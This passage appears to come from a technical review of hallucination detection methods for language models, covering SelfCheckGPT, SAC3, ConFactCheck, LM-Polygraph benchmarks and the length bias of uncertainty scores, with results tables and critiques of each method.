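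### The GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues needed text with realistic errors, so they built a dataset from WikiBio, a collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, mostly about people. They drew 238 subjects at random from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio's test set, to avoid very obscure subjects. They then asked GPT-3 to write a Wikipedia passage about each. The passages averaged 185 tokens and contained 1,908 sentences in total.

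Annotators labelled 39.9% of the sentences major inaccurate (wholly invented), 33.1% minor inaccurate (partly false) and 27.0% accurate. A sentence counts as a hallucination in this experiment if any of it is false. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement was moderate on the three labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.595, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and better on whether a sentence was accurate or inaccurate (0.748). When the two annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label.

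The table compares GPT-3's own token probabilities with SelfCheckGPT. The first three columns of figures are AUC-PR in per cent. The "Wholly false" column excludes 32 passages that were entirely invented. The last column is the Pearson correlation between a passage's average score and its average human label, where major inaccurate counts as 1, minor inaccurate as 0.5 and accurate as 0.

| Method | Any false content | Wholly false | True sentences | Correlation for passages |
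|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | |
| Average negative log-probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 0.570 |
| Maximum negative log-probability | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 | 0.578 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 0.582 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 0.611 |
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram maximum | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 0.647 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 0.741 |
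| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 0.783 |

The prompt version is best in every column. For sentences with any false content, it scores 93.4% where chance is 73.0%. That is about three-quarters of the way from chance to a perfect score, while the best token score gets about halfway. The NLI version is close behind in most columns. The BERTScore version is worse than the average log-probability at finding true sentences and those with any false content, though it does surprisingly well on wholly false ones.

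The most puzzling result is that the unigram model, a word count that ignores context and only crudely approximates GPT-3's probabilities, tracked the accuracy of passages better than those probabilities did. Longer contexts should approximate the probabilities better, but with the maximum score they made sentence-level detection steadily worse, from 85.6% with single words to 84.1% with five-word sequences. The maximum score probably works because it measures whether a specific word recurs anywhere in the other passages, which is closer to measuring whether the fact recurs than a next-token probability is. With the average score, a longer context instead raised the correlation with human labels, from 0.407 for single words to 0.622 for three-word sequences.

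### Is the comparison fair to token probabilities?

These results don't show that text is a better source of information than probabilities. SelfCheckGPT used 20 extra passages for every answer, while the token scores used only the answer. Manakul and colleagues did not test a method that combined the extra passages with their probabilities, such as semantic entropy. The five-token limit of GPT-3's interface also weakened the entropy scores.

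The prompt version had help from a second model as well. GPT-3 wrote all the passages, but ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) did the judging in the main results. A smaller test used four samples per passage and compared the two judges:

| Judge | Samples | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 | 0.783 |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 0.765 |
| GPT-3 | 4 | 0.731 |
| NLI model | 20 | 0.741 |

When GPT-3 judges its own text, the prompt version still beats every token score but no longer beats the NLI version. The sample sizes differ, though, and GPT-3 might have caught up with 20 samples. GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave the same answer on 82% of the 7,632 comparisons. In the table, cutting the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered ChatGPT's score by less than 0.02, so most of the benefit probably comes from the first few. The n-gram version needed the most samples before its performance levelled off.

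Using fewer samples also costs less. The full experiment required 38,160 judgments, one for each pair of sentence and sample, which cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at the time. Because of this cost, Manakul and colleagues suggested that the NLI version might be the most practical choice, and *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses it as a baseline for the same reason.

The choice of subjects may matter more than any of this. Biographies suit a method that looks for disagreement because they are full of dates, places and job titles that a model can easily invent differently each time. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that the passages are mostly about individuals and propose extending the work to places and objects.

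Another limitation is that one sentence can contain both true and false facts. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) addresses this by breaking the main answer and the samples into triples, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and scoring each triple against the samples. The triples' scores can be combined, for example by averaging, into a sentence score that is comparable with those of other methods.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

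Borrowing an open model's probabilities for the finished text is cheaper than drawing more samples. Manakul and colleagues tried nine such proxy models on the GPT-3 passages, and most were useless for this purpose. The table shows the average negative log-probability under some of them:

| Source of the probabilities | AUC-PR, any false content | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 83.2% | 0.570 |
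| LLaMA 30B | 75.4% | 0.217 |
| LLaMA 13B | 74.2% | 0.133 |
| LLaMA 7B | 71.7% | −0.027 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 69.0% | −0.318 |
| OPT 30B | 67.7% | −0.321 |

Only the two larger LLaMA models scored above chance (73.0%), and not by much. The negative correlations mean that OPT and GPT-NeoX tended to assign lower probabilities to accurate passages than to inaccurate ones. With the maximum in place of the average, OPT 30B's correlation fell to −0.495.

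Manakul and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in style between models. This explains why the scores would be noisy, but perhaps not why accurate passages score as less probable than invented ones. Accurate passages may contain more specific names and dates, which get low probabilities from a model that hasn't learned them, while invented passages may rely on stock phrases.

Entropy was more robust. LLaMA 30B's average entropy had a correlation of 0.338 with the human labels, and OPT 30B's was close to zero instead of strongly negative. Every version of SelfCheckGPT in the main table still did much better, so the proxy saves computation but is much less accurate.

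### Replacing the samples with a reference text

The comparison step doesn't have to use the model's own samples. Manakul and colleagues replaced all 20 with the real opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article:

| Version | Wholly false (AUC-PR) | True sentences (AUC-PR) | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, own samples | 45.2% | 66.1% | 0.741 |
| NLI, Wikipedia | 48.1% | 71.6% | 0.788 |
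| Prompt, own samples | 53.2% | 67.1% | 0.783 |
| Prompt, Wikipedia | 65.3% | 73.1% | 0.859 |

One reliable paragraph was therefore more useful than 20 samples. But for sentences with any false content, the prompt version barely improved (93.4% against 93.6%), and the NLI version did slightly worse. The unigram version's correlation fell from 0.647 to 0.287 because a single paragraph has too little text for useful word counts.

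The gap between the two sources gives some idea of what self-checking misses. A model's samples can repeat its errors or leave out true details. But the Wikipedia paragraph is also incomplete, so a checker with good sources could score above 0.859.

### Changing the question, or the model

Like semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT misses an error that the model repeats in every sample. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether pi is smaller than 3.2, and it gave the wrong answer each time. They also found cases where the main answer is correct but samples at a higher temperature are wrong, so the check wrongly flags the main answer. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, likewise warn that consistency methods are weak at detecting subtle factual errors and depend heavily on the variety of prompts and the sampling method.

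SAC3 rephrases the question as well as varying the random seed. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number, it kept answering no and giving false factors. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly answered yes. Repeating the original question would give a disagreement score of 0, but rephrasing it gives a score of 1.

The method has a language model write $k$ rephrasings, then checks that each really has the same meaning as the original. The target model answers them all, and the score is the share of answers that conflict with the original one:

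$$\text{SAC3-Q} = \frac{1}{k\,n_q}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_q} C\big((x_0, s_0),\,(x_j, s_j^i)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ and $s_0$ are the original question and answer, $s_j^i$ is the $i$-th answer to rephrasing $x_j$, and $C$ is 0 if the two question-answer pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't. The comparison has to include the questions because different answers can make the same claim, such as "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" and "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

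Zhang and colleagues also put the questions to a second model, the verifier. This gives two more scores, one for the original question (M) and one for the rephrased questions (QM), and the full method combines all three:

$$\text{SAC3-all} = \text{Q} + \lambda\,(\text{M} + \text{QM})$$

where $\lambda$ reflects how much the user trusts the verifier. It was 1 in the main experiments.

The target model was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the baseline compared the original answer with ten answers sampled for the same question. On 500 questions about prime numbers, rephrasing the question raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994. On 500 questions about whether a state ever had a senator from a given college, it rose from 0.561 to 0.997.

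These figures are almost certainly too high. The correct answer was "yes" to every prime-number question and "no" to every senator question, and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves. A model that said "yes" to every rephrased question about primes would have got a perfect AUROC even if it couldn't do arithmetic.

The results on open questions are more informative. Zhang and colleagues labelled 250 GPT-3.5-turbo answers by hand for each of two datasets. The verifier in this table is Guanaco 33B, an open model:

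| Method | HotpotQA (AUROC) | NQ-Open (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples of the same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rephrased questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Rephrased questions, put to the verifier | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| All combined | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rephrasing helped by about 0.07 on both datasets, and by a similar amount when GPT-4 was the target model. The verifier helped only on HotpotQA, where Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed the target model. The improvement there may therefore come more from the verifier's more accurate answers than from checking consistency.

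Adding a badly chosen verifier can make detection worse. In a test on the senator questions where every answer was false, rephrasing alone caught 97.0% of the false answers, but adding Guanaco reduced this to 85.6%. Both verifiers refused to answer many of these questions because they lacked the information, so they could not contradict the false answers.

The full method also needs about three times as many answers as plain self-checking, plus the calls that write and check the rephrasings. The gains became small after about five rephrasings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

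### Checking only the key facts

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) proposes ConFactCheck, which tests only names, dates and similar items, since most words in a passage are not facts that need checking. In the paper's example, the model under test writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. A second, small model writes a question for each key fact, including one about the years. The model under test answers each question once, at low temperature, and this time gives 1978, 1986 and 2022. GPT-4.1-mini compares the two versions and marks the years as inconsistent. One of the sentence's three facts has failed, so its score at this stage is 1/3.

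Facts that pass go through a second test. The program applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers could have come from a given distribution, to the probabilities of the top five tokens when the model regenerated the fact. If they are compatible with a uniform distribution, the program treats the model as unsure and marks the fact as hallucinated. This step needs token probabilities, so the complete method is grey-box rather than black-box.

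Gupta and colleagues compared it with SelfCheckGPT and the rephrasing part of SAC3, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two models answered three sets of questions, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled the answers. For WikiBio, they used the existing GPT-3 passages and human labels. The table gives the AUC-PR for each dataset and model, and its last two rows give the average time per question on NQ-Open.

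| Dataset and model | SelfCheckGPT, question answering | SelfCheckGPT, prompt | SAC3, rephrased questions | ConFactCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| WebQA, Llama | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| WebQA, Qwen | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
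| WikiBio, Llama | 0.83 | 0.92 | | 0.86 |
| WikiBio, Qwen | 0.83 | 0.90 | | 0.85 |
| Seconds, Llama | 58.9 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Seconds, Qwen | 47.9 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 9.0 |

Gupta and colleagues describe their method, ConFactCheck, as more accurate than the existing baselines, but the table doesn't really support this. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT scores higher in four of the eight comparisons and ConFactCheck in three, with one tie, and both average 0.785. ConFactCheck's main advantage is speed, but it is only about 1.4 times as fast, even though it averages 3.8 calls per question instead of 20.

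ConFactCheck is weaker without the token probabilities. On Llama's answers to NQ-Open, comparing facts alone gave an AUC-PR of 0.66, against 0.73 for the complete method and 0.76 for SelfCheckGPT's prompt version. For Qwen, the probabilities made much less difference, with 0.79 without them and 0.80 with them.

The choice of key facts may also matter little. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the names and dates with the same number of random tokens, the AUC-PR changed by no more than 0.02 in any of the six tests. On WebQA with Llama, the random tokens did slightly better. The method may work mainly because it asks the model several new questions about its answer, whatever those questions are about.

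SAC3's low values call for some caution because the researchers used only five samples and applied fixed thresholds to its scores, which may have discarded some of the ranking. The chance level for each question set is also unknown, since the paper doesn't report what share of Llama's and Qwen's answers were wrong. Models from the Phi-3 family got about half of the WebQA questions wrong. If Llama's share was similar, SelfCheckGPT's 0.54 on that dataset is hardly better than chance.

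In 2023 LLaMA could not act as the judge, but in these WikiBio results, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ran the prompt version with an AUC-PR of 0.90 to 0.92, nearly as high as ChatGPT's 0.934. A user no longer needs a large commercial model for the comparison step, at least for passages of this kind.

### Tests on newer models

The GPT-3 passages are a narrow basis for judging a method that people now apply to quite different models. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the BERTScore and NLI versions on 17 datasets, including code and mathematics as well as factual questions. They drew five samples per question at temperature 1 and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. The table compares each version's mean AUROC with that of perplexity, which needs token probabilities but no samples. The 70B row covers only seven of the datasets.

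| Model | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.719 | 0.696 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.604 | 0.622 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.672 | 0.645 | 0.718 |

Perplexity did better than both versions of SelfCheckGPT for every model except the smallest. This is nearly the reverse of the result for the GPT-3 biographies, where SelfCheckGPT's NLI version did far better than the token scores. The NLI version also took about 441 seconds to score 100 answers on the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 4.5 seconds for perplexity. Nearly all the difference was the time needed to generate the samples.

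The type of question partly explains the reversal. On TriviaQA, the NLI version scored higher than perplexity for all four models with up to 14 billion parameters, with the largest gap for Qwen3 8B (0.836 against 0.757). It scored lower only for the 70B model (0.720 against 0.788). Tasks such as code and science problems, for which NLI models are poorly suited, lower its overall average.

Li and colleagues' implementation also differs from the original. They used 5 samples instead of 20 and an older NLI model. They kept the neutral label, so in the earlier example a passage that doesn't mention the designer would contribute 0.018 instead of 0.731. They also scored a whole answer by its worst sentence. Nobody has shown which of these changes matters. The comparison also leaves out the prompt version, which was the strongest in 2023.

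This benchmark may overstate AUROC values near chance (0.5). Its main table has many values just above 0.5 but none below. Some should have fallen below by luck alone, so the researchers may have reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round.

Readers also need to check which version of SelfCheckGPT a recent paper uses. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses the n-gram version and rescales its scores so that higher values mean more consistency, the reverse of the original scale. A poor result for one version is weak evidence about the others, because their correlations with human labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.78 on the same passages.

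Some researchers use SelfCheckGPT to grade models rather than to find errors in particular answers. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a set of tests for commercial and open models. The leading systems, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, were highly consistent but did less well on tests of factual accuracy such as SimpleQA, a set of short questions about little-known facts. Deniz and colleagues conclude that consistency alone doesn't ensure truth. But they test consistency and accuracy on different questions, so we can't infer from the gap how often these models repeat the same error, or how many of their errors SelfCheckGPT would catch.

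## How well do these scores find errors across tasks?

Most of the results so far come from short factual questions, and each paper chose its own models, datasets and rules for judging answers. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library, makes the scores easier to compare by generating the answers, token probabilities and samples once and computing many scores from them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) turned the library into a benchmark with eleven datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and the checking of single claims in four languages.

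Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used the library to compare 46 scores on four kinds of task:

- **Short factual answers.** The model answers questions about Wikipedia pages from memory.
- **Long texts.** The model writes at length about a topic, and a second model checks each claim against Wikipedia.
- **Answers from a supplied document.** The model summarises a text, answers questions about it or turns data into prose. Human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicts or doesn't support, and one marked passage makes the whole answer an error.
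- **False premises.** The question is about something that doesn't exist, and the correct response is to say so.

The models were Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They are several years old, but the choice was limited because the human annotations exist only for answers from a fixed set of models. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers on the other three tasks. Each model gave about 2,000 answers per task, and between 57% and 96% of them were errors.

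### Results by task

The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models:

| Score | Short answers | Long texts | Supplied document | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| CCP | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
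| LUQ | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| AttentionScore | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The comparison includes methods closely related to MARS and SelfCheckGPT, but not those two themselves. LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification) measures how well ten sampled answers support one another. Like SelfCheckGPT's NLI version, it drops the neutral label, but it compares the samples only with each other, not with the answer the user reads. TokenSAR, which is closely related to MARS, scored 0.70 on short answers, compared with 0.64 for the plain average. On long texts and false premises, TokenSAR and the plain average scored within 0.01 of each other.

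Nearly all the uncertainty scores find errors in short answers to some extent, and those based on agreement between samples work best. There is still a lot of room for improvement. No uncertainty score averaged more than 0.75 on this task, while AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, reached 0.90 when it could see the reference answer.

Scores do much worse when the model has a document to work from. One reason is that annotators count a true fact in a summary as a hallucination if the document doesn't mention it, but the model may have learned the fact in training and give it a high probability. Errors also take up little of the text. Annotators marked passages in 1,207 of Llama 2 7B's answers, but the marked passages made up at least a quarter of the tokens in only 134 of them. A score for the whole answer therefore mostly reflects text without errors.

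The scores detected contradictions of the document more easily than unsupported additions. For Llama 2 13B, the best score reached an AUROC of 0.75 on contradictions and 0.67 on additions, and the pattern was the same for the other two models. Both values are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from 45 scores tested on the same data.

### What a below-chance score means

The results for Llama 2 13B alone show how a score can be worse than useless:

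| Score | Short answers | Long texts | Supplied document | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Number of tokens | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

When the model is given a document, mean token entropy finds errors at close to chance. On questions with false premises, the right answer is a refusal and a wrong answer describes something that doesn't exist. Mean token entropy scores 0.26 on these questions, meaning that the wrong answer has the higher entropy in only 26% of pairs. The model was usually more certain, token by token, when it made things up, so a system that rejected the most uncertain answers would tend to remove correct refusals and keep made-up answers.

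Length probably explains most of this. The number of tokens alone has an AUROC of 0.87, which means that inventions were usually longer than refusals. Averages tend to fall as an answer gets longer, as an earlier section showed. The sum and the average use the same log-probabilities, but the sum has an AUROC of 0.76 and the average has one of 0.25. On long texts, 99% of this model's answers reached the 256-token limit, so length barely varied, and the sum and the average have the same AUROC.

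A user needs labelled answers from the right model and the right task to know whether high or low values of a score indicate errors. Reversing a below-chance score would turn 0.26 into 0.74, but the reversed score would get 0.45 on short answers from the same model and 0.44 on false premises from Mistral 7B, where the original got 0.56.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Agnimo and colleagues ranked the scores separately for each model and task, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they kept the model and changed the task, the average τ was between 0.09 and 0.13, which means that only about 55% of pairs of scores stayed in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Rankings agreed more when they kept the task and changed the model. The average τ was then 0.71 on long texts and 0.66 on short answers,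 but only 0.34 with a supplied document and 0.30 on false premises.

CCP comes closest to a safe default because it had a high average AUROC and its rank varied less than that of most other scores. But it fell to or below chance in some groups of document-based answers. The results may also not exactly reflect the published method, because LM-Polygraph's version of CCP uses an NLI model to compare the alternative tokens on their own instead of in their sentences. CocoaMSP, which multiplies the summed negative log-probability by the disagreement between samples, did about as well as CCP but needs the extra samples.

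The worst-performing scores were more consistent across models and tasks. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer's internal representation is from those of a set of reference answers, was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. A hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so there is no strong reason to expect its representation to look unusual.

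Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) did include MARS and SelfCheckGPT in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. They tested small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on trivia (TriviaQA), school maths (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The study covers answers with and without written-out reasoning, but the results below are only for answers without it. The table gives AUROC for the two Qwen3 models. Deg is the average disagreement between pairs of sampled answers.

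| Score | Trivia, 1.7B | Trivia, 4B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Code, 1.7B | Code, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.473 | 0.610 | 0.561 | 0.475 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.387 | 0.454 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| MARS | 0.717 | 0.824 | 0.394 | 0.464 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.438 | 0.545 | 0.513 | 0.458 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.459 | 0.511 | 0.531 | 0.471 |
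| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.457 | 0.518 | 0.546 | 0.483 |

MARS improves on perplexity by 0.01 or less in five of the six columns and does 0.08 worse in the other. All the scores find errors reasonably well on trivia, but most are close to chance on maths and code. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the code figures are uncertain by about 0.04 or 0.05 in either direction.

On trivia, the probability of the answer clearly beats every sampling method for Qwen3 4B. For Llama 3.2 1B, the sampling methods do better, with SelfCheckGPT scoring 0.796 and Deg 0.814, compared with 0.618 for the probability. This gap is larger than most improvements that papers report for a new method, and it comes from changing the model on the same questions.

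Ou and colleagues conclude that the best methods overall are Deg and EigV, a similar measure of how many distinct meanings the samples contain. Their ranking for direct answers averages seven metrics over the Qwen3 and Llama models and all three tasks, so it doesn't show exceptions like Qwen3 4B on trivia. The average also includes calibration metrics, which depend on how the researchers scaled each score.

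They also find that methods that ask the model to assess its own answer, such as P(True), are more consistent across tasks. The maths results don't support this well. For Qwen3 4B, the near-chance scores imply that only about 4% of the direct answers were right. At that rate, even a perfect ranking would give an average accuracy after rejection of about 0.17. They list P(True) at 0.38, which must come from a different, more accurate set of answers, so the comparison is unfair.

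On trivia, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.858 for Qwen3 4B and 0.650 for the 1.7B version. It performed at chance on short answers for the older models that Agnimo and colleagues used. Models seem to vary widely in how well they can assess themselves, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Finding the error in a long text

A user who reads a biography needs to know which statements to doubt, and one number for the whole text can't tell them. The LM-Polygraph benchmark adapts several short-answer scores by applying them to single claims. A language model extracts the claims, and the program finds the tokens that belong to each one. The probability of a claim is then

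$$p(C) = \prod_{t \in C} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $C$ is the set of token positions in the claim. Mean and maximum entropy and perplexity work in the same way. For P(True), the program asks the model about each claim separately.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues leave out the sampling methods when scoring individual claims, because another sampled text may not mention the claim at all. SelfCheckGPT and the claim-by-claim questions of Farquhar and colleagues, both described earlier, avoid this problem. Bakman and colleagues also use such questions in their 2025 comparison of 19 methods. The questions allow any short-answer score to be used on a long text, but they require several extra model calls for every claim, and the score then measures the model's uncertainty about a new question, asked outside the original passage.

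Without such a step, semantic entropy will probably put nearly every long sample in a group of its own. This may be why it scored only 0.54 on long texts in the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues. LUQ, which uses degrees of support instead of strict groups, scored 0.65.

The low scores on long texts are also partly due to how the test defines an error. It grades each answer by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and counts any grade below 0.5 as an error. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. An answer with ten claims, all true, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.31, so its grade is 0.48 and it counts as an error.

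This particularly affected Llama 2 13B, whose answers contained only about 19 claims each. Of its 1,999 answers, 1,879 had a recall below 0.5, but only 1,262 had a precision below 0.5. The scores therefore had to detect incomplete answers as well as false ones, and there is no obvious reason why token probabilities should reveal that an answer is incomplete.

Document-based answers would be a better test of whether scores can locate an error, since the annotators marked the exact words. Agnimo and colleagues leave that test to future work, but they checked whether scores track how much of an answer is hallucinated. The methods that ranked answers well by their share of contradictions tended to rank them badly by their share of unsupported additions, and vice versa. Rankings based on simple correlation didn't show this reversal, so it may depend on the metric.

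### When the grader and the score share a bias

All these figures depend on labels, and most of the labels come from automatic graders. If a grader's mistakes are random, they make the scores look worse than they are but don't change their ranking. For example, if half of the answers are right and the grader randomly mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 will appear to have 0.66.

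Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that this protection disappears if the grader's mistakes are correlated with the uncertainty score. Their main example is answer length. Many papers grade answers using ROUGE-L, which is based on the words an answer shares with a reference in the same order. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer that matches with the share of the reference that matches, so extra words lower the grade even if they are true.

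We can see the effect using the three answers about Canberra from earlier. All of them are correct, and the reference is the single word "Canberra". With an $n$-word answer, F1 is $2/(n+1)$, and the usual threshold is 0.5:

| Answer | F1 | Grade | Summed negative log-probability | Average negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 1.00 | right | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.40 | wrong | 0.998 | 0.249 |
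| Twenty-word answer | 0.10 | wrong | 1.433 | 0.072 |

The two answers graded "wrong" have a higher sum than the one graded "right", so the sum gets a perfect AUROC of 1. They also have a lower average, so the average gets 0. But all three answers are correct, so neither AUROC measures how well the score detects errors. The sum gets 1 because longer answers have higher sums and the grader is more likely to reject them even when they are correct.

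Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods for this effect, using four models, four question-answering datasets and seven graders. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader, and answer probability, perplexity and trained classifiers changed position the most. As a check, they also used answer length as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive with the real methods under graders that measure word overlap or compare embeddings, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

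Four people then labeled each of 450 answers. Scores from language-model judges, including AlignScore, matched these labels best. The recall version of ROUGE-L came next. It avoids the length problem because it checks only how much of the reference appears in the answer, but it rewards a model that lists several cities and happens to include the right one. The F1 version was very sensitive to its threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets.

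This bias is a reason to be careful with some earlier results. Santilli et al. report that earlier studies, including those by Kuhn et al. and Duan et al., graded answers using ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5. In Duan et al.'s tests, entropy based on the plain sum did nearly as well as TokenSAR, but a grader that penalises long answers could have improved its result. The bias matters less on datasets such as TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are a few words long.

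Language-model judges are better, but if the same model grades the answers and takes part in the uncertainty method, its mistakes could favour that method. In the four-task comparison, Agnimo and colleagues replaced their Llama judge with one from the Qwen family, and the rankings of the scores hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.906 in all nine cases, even for Mistral's long texts, where the two judges agreed on only 72% of answers. This suggests that the rankings don't depend on errors specific to one judge, though it doesn't prove that either judge is right.

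### When long answers really are worse

Longer answers can be more likely to contain errors, so a score's link to length isn't always a flaw in the measurement. In the document-based task, where people labelled the answers, the share of Llama 2 13B answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Part of this increase is expected, because one bad passage makes the whole answer count as an error. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, a ten-sentence answer has a 40% chance of containing at least one.

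Longer answers have more errors, so a score can do well just by tracking length, which a user could measure directly. To check for this, Agnimo and colleagues split the answers into five groups by length and measured AUROC within each group. For Mistral 7B, the summed log-probability and CCP still scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group, so they carry information beyond length. For both Llama models, they fell to around chance or below. The summed log-probability's overall AUROC of 0.63 for Llama 2 13B therefore seems to come mostly from tracking length.

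AttentionScore also calls for caution because its correlation with answer length was 0.61. It sums a quantity based on the model's attention weights over every token, including those in the prompt. For Llama 2 13B, it detected errors no better than the token count did on false premises, and worse on supplied documents.

### Correcting for length

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin and colleagues fitted a straight line to each score against length to measure how strongly the score depends on it. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, with lengths and scores on normalised scales. A positive slope means the value rises with length. The last row gives the slopes for output quality, measured by a translation metric (COMET), AlignScore and accuracy respectively.

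| | German–English translation | News summaries | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.445 | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| Average negative log-probability | −0.076 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.113 | −0.283 | −0.098 |
| Sequence entropy, plain | 0.428 | 0.042 | 0.273 |
| Sequence entropy, length-normalised | −0.006 | −0.026 | 0.096 |
| Quality of the output | −0.027 | 0.062 | −0.277 |

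In translation and maths, dividing the summed log-probability by length replaces a strong upward trend with a weaker downward one. Across all 24 combinations of model and translation dataset, the slope was between 0.20 and 0.63 for the sum and between −0.18 and 0 for the average. In news summaries, the downward trend is steeper than the upward one it replaces. Dividing by length helps sequence entropy more, bringing its slope closer to zero in all three tasks.

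The correction subtracts the trend. For tasks where quality doesn't depend on length, one fits a line to the scores of a set of unlabelled answers and keeps only what the line doesn't explain:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

where $u$ is the original score, $L$ is the length of the answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the slope and intercept of the line. A corrected score above zero means that the answer is more uncertain than is typical for its length.

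In maths, longer answers are wrong more often, so removing the whole length trend would discard useful information. In that case, the method also fits a second line, $\delta L + \gamma$, to the quality of labelled answers and subtracts it. The slope of quality in the table is −0.277, so subtracting it makes the corrected score rise with length at a rate of 0.277. This reduces the slope of the sum, which already had the right sign, and reverses the slope of the average.

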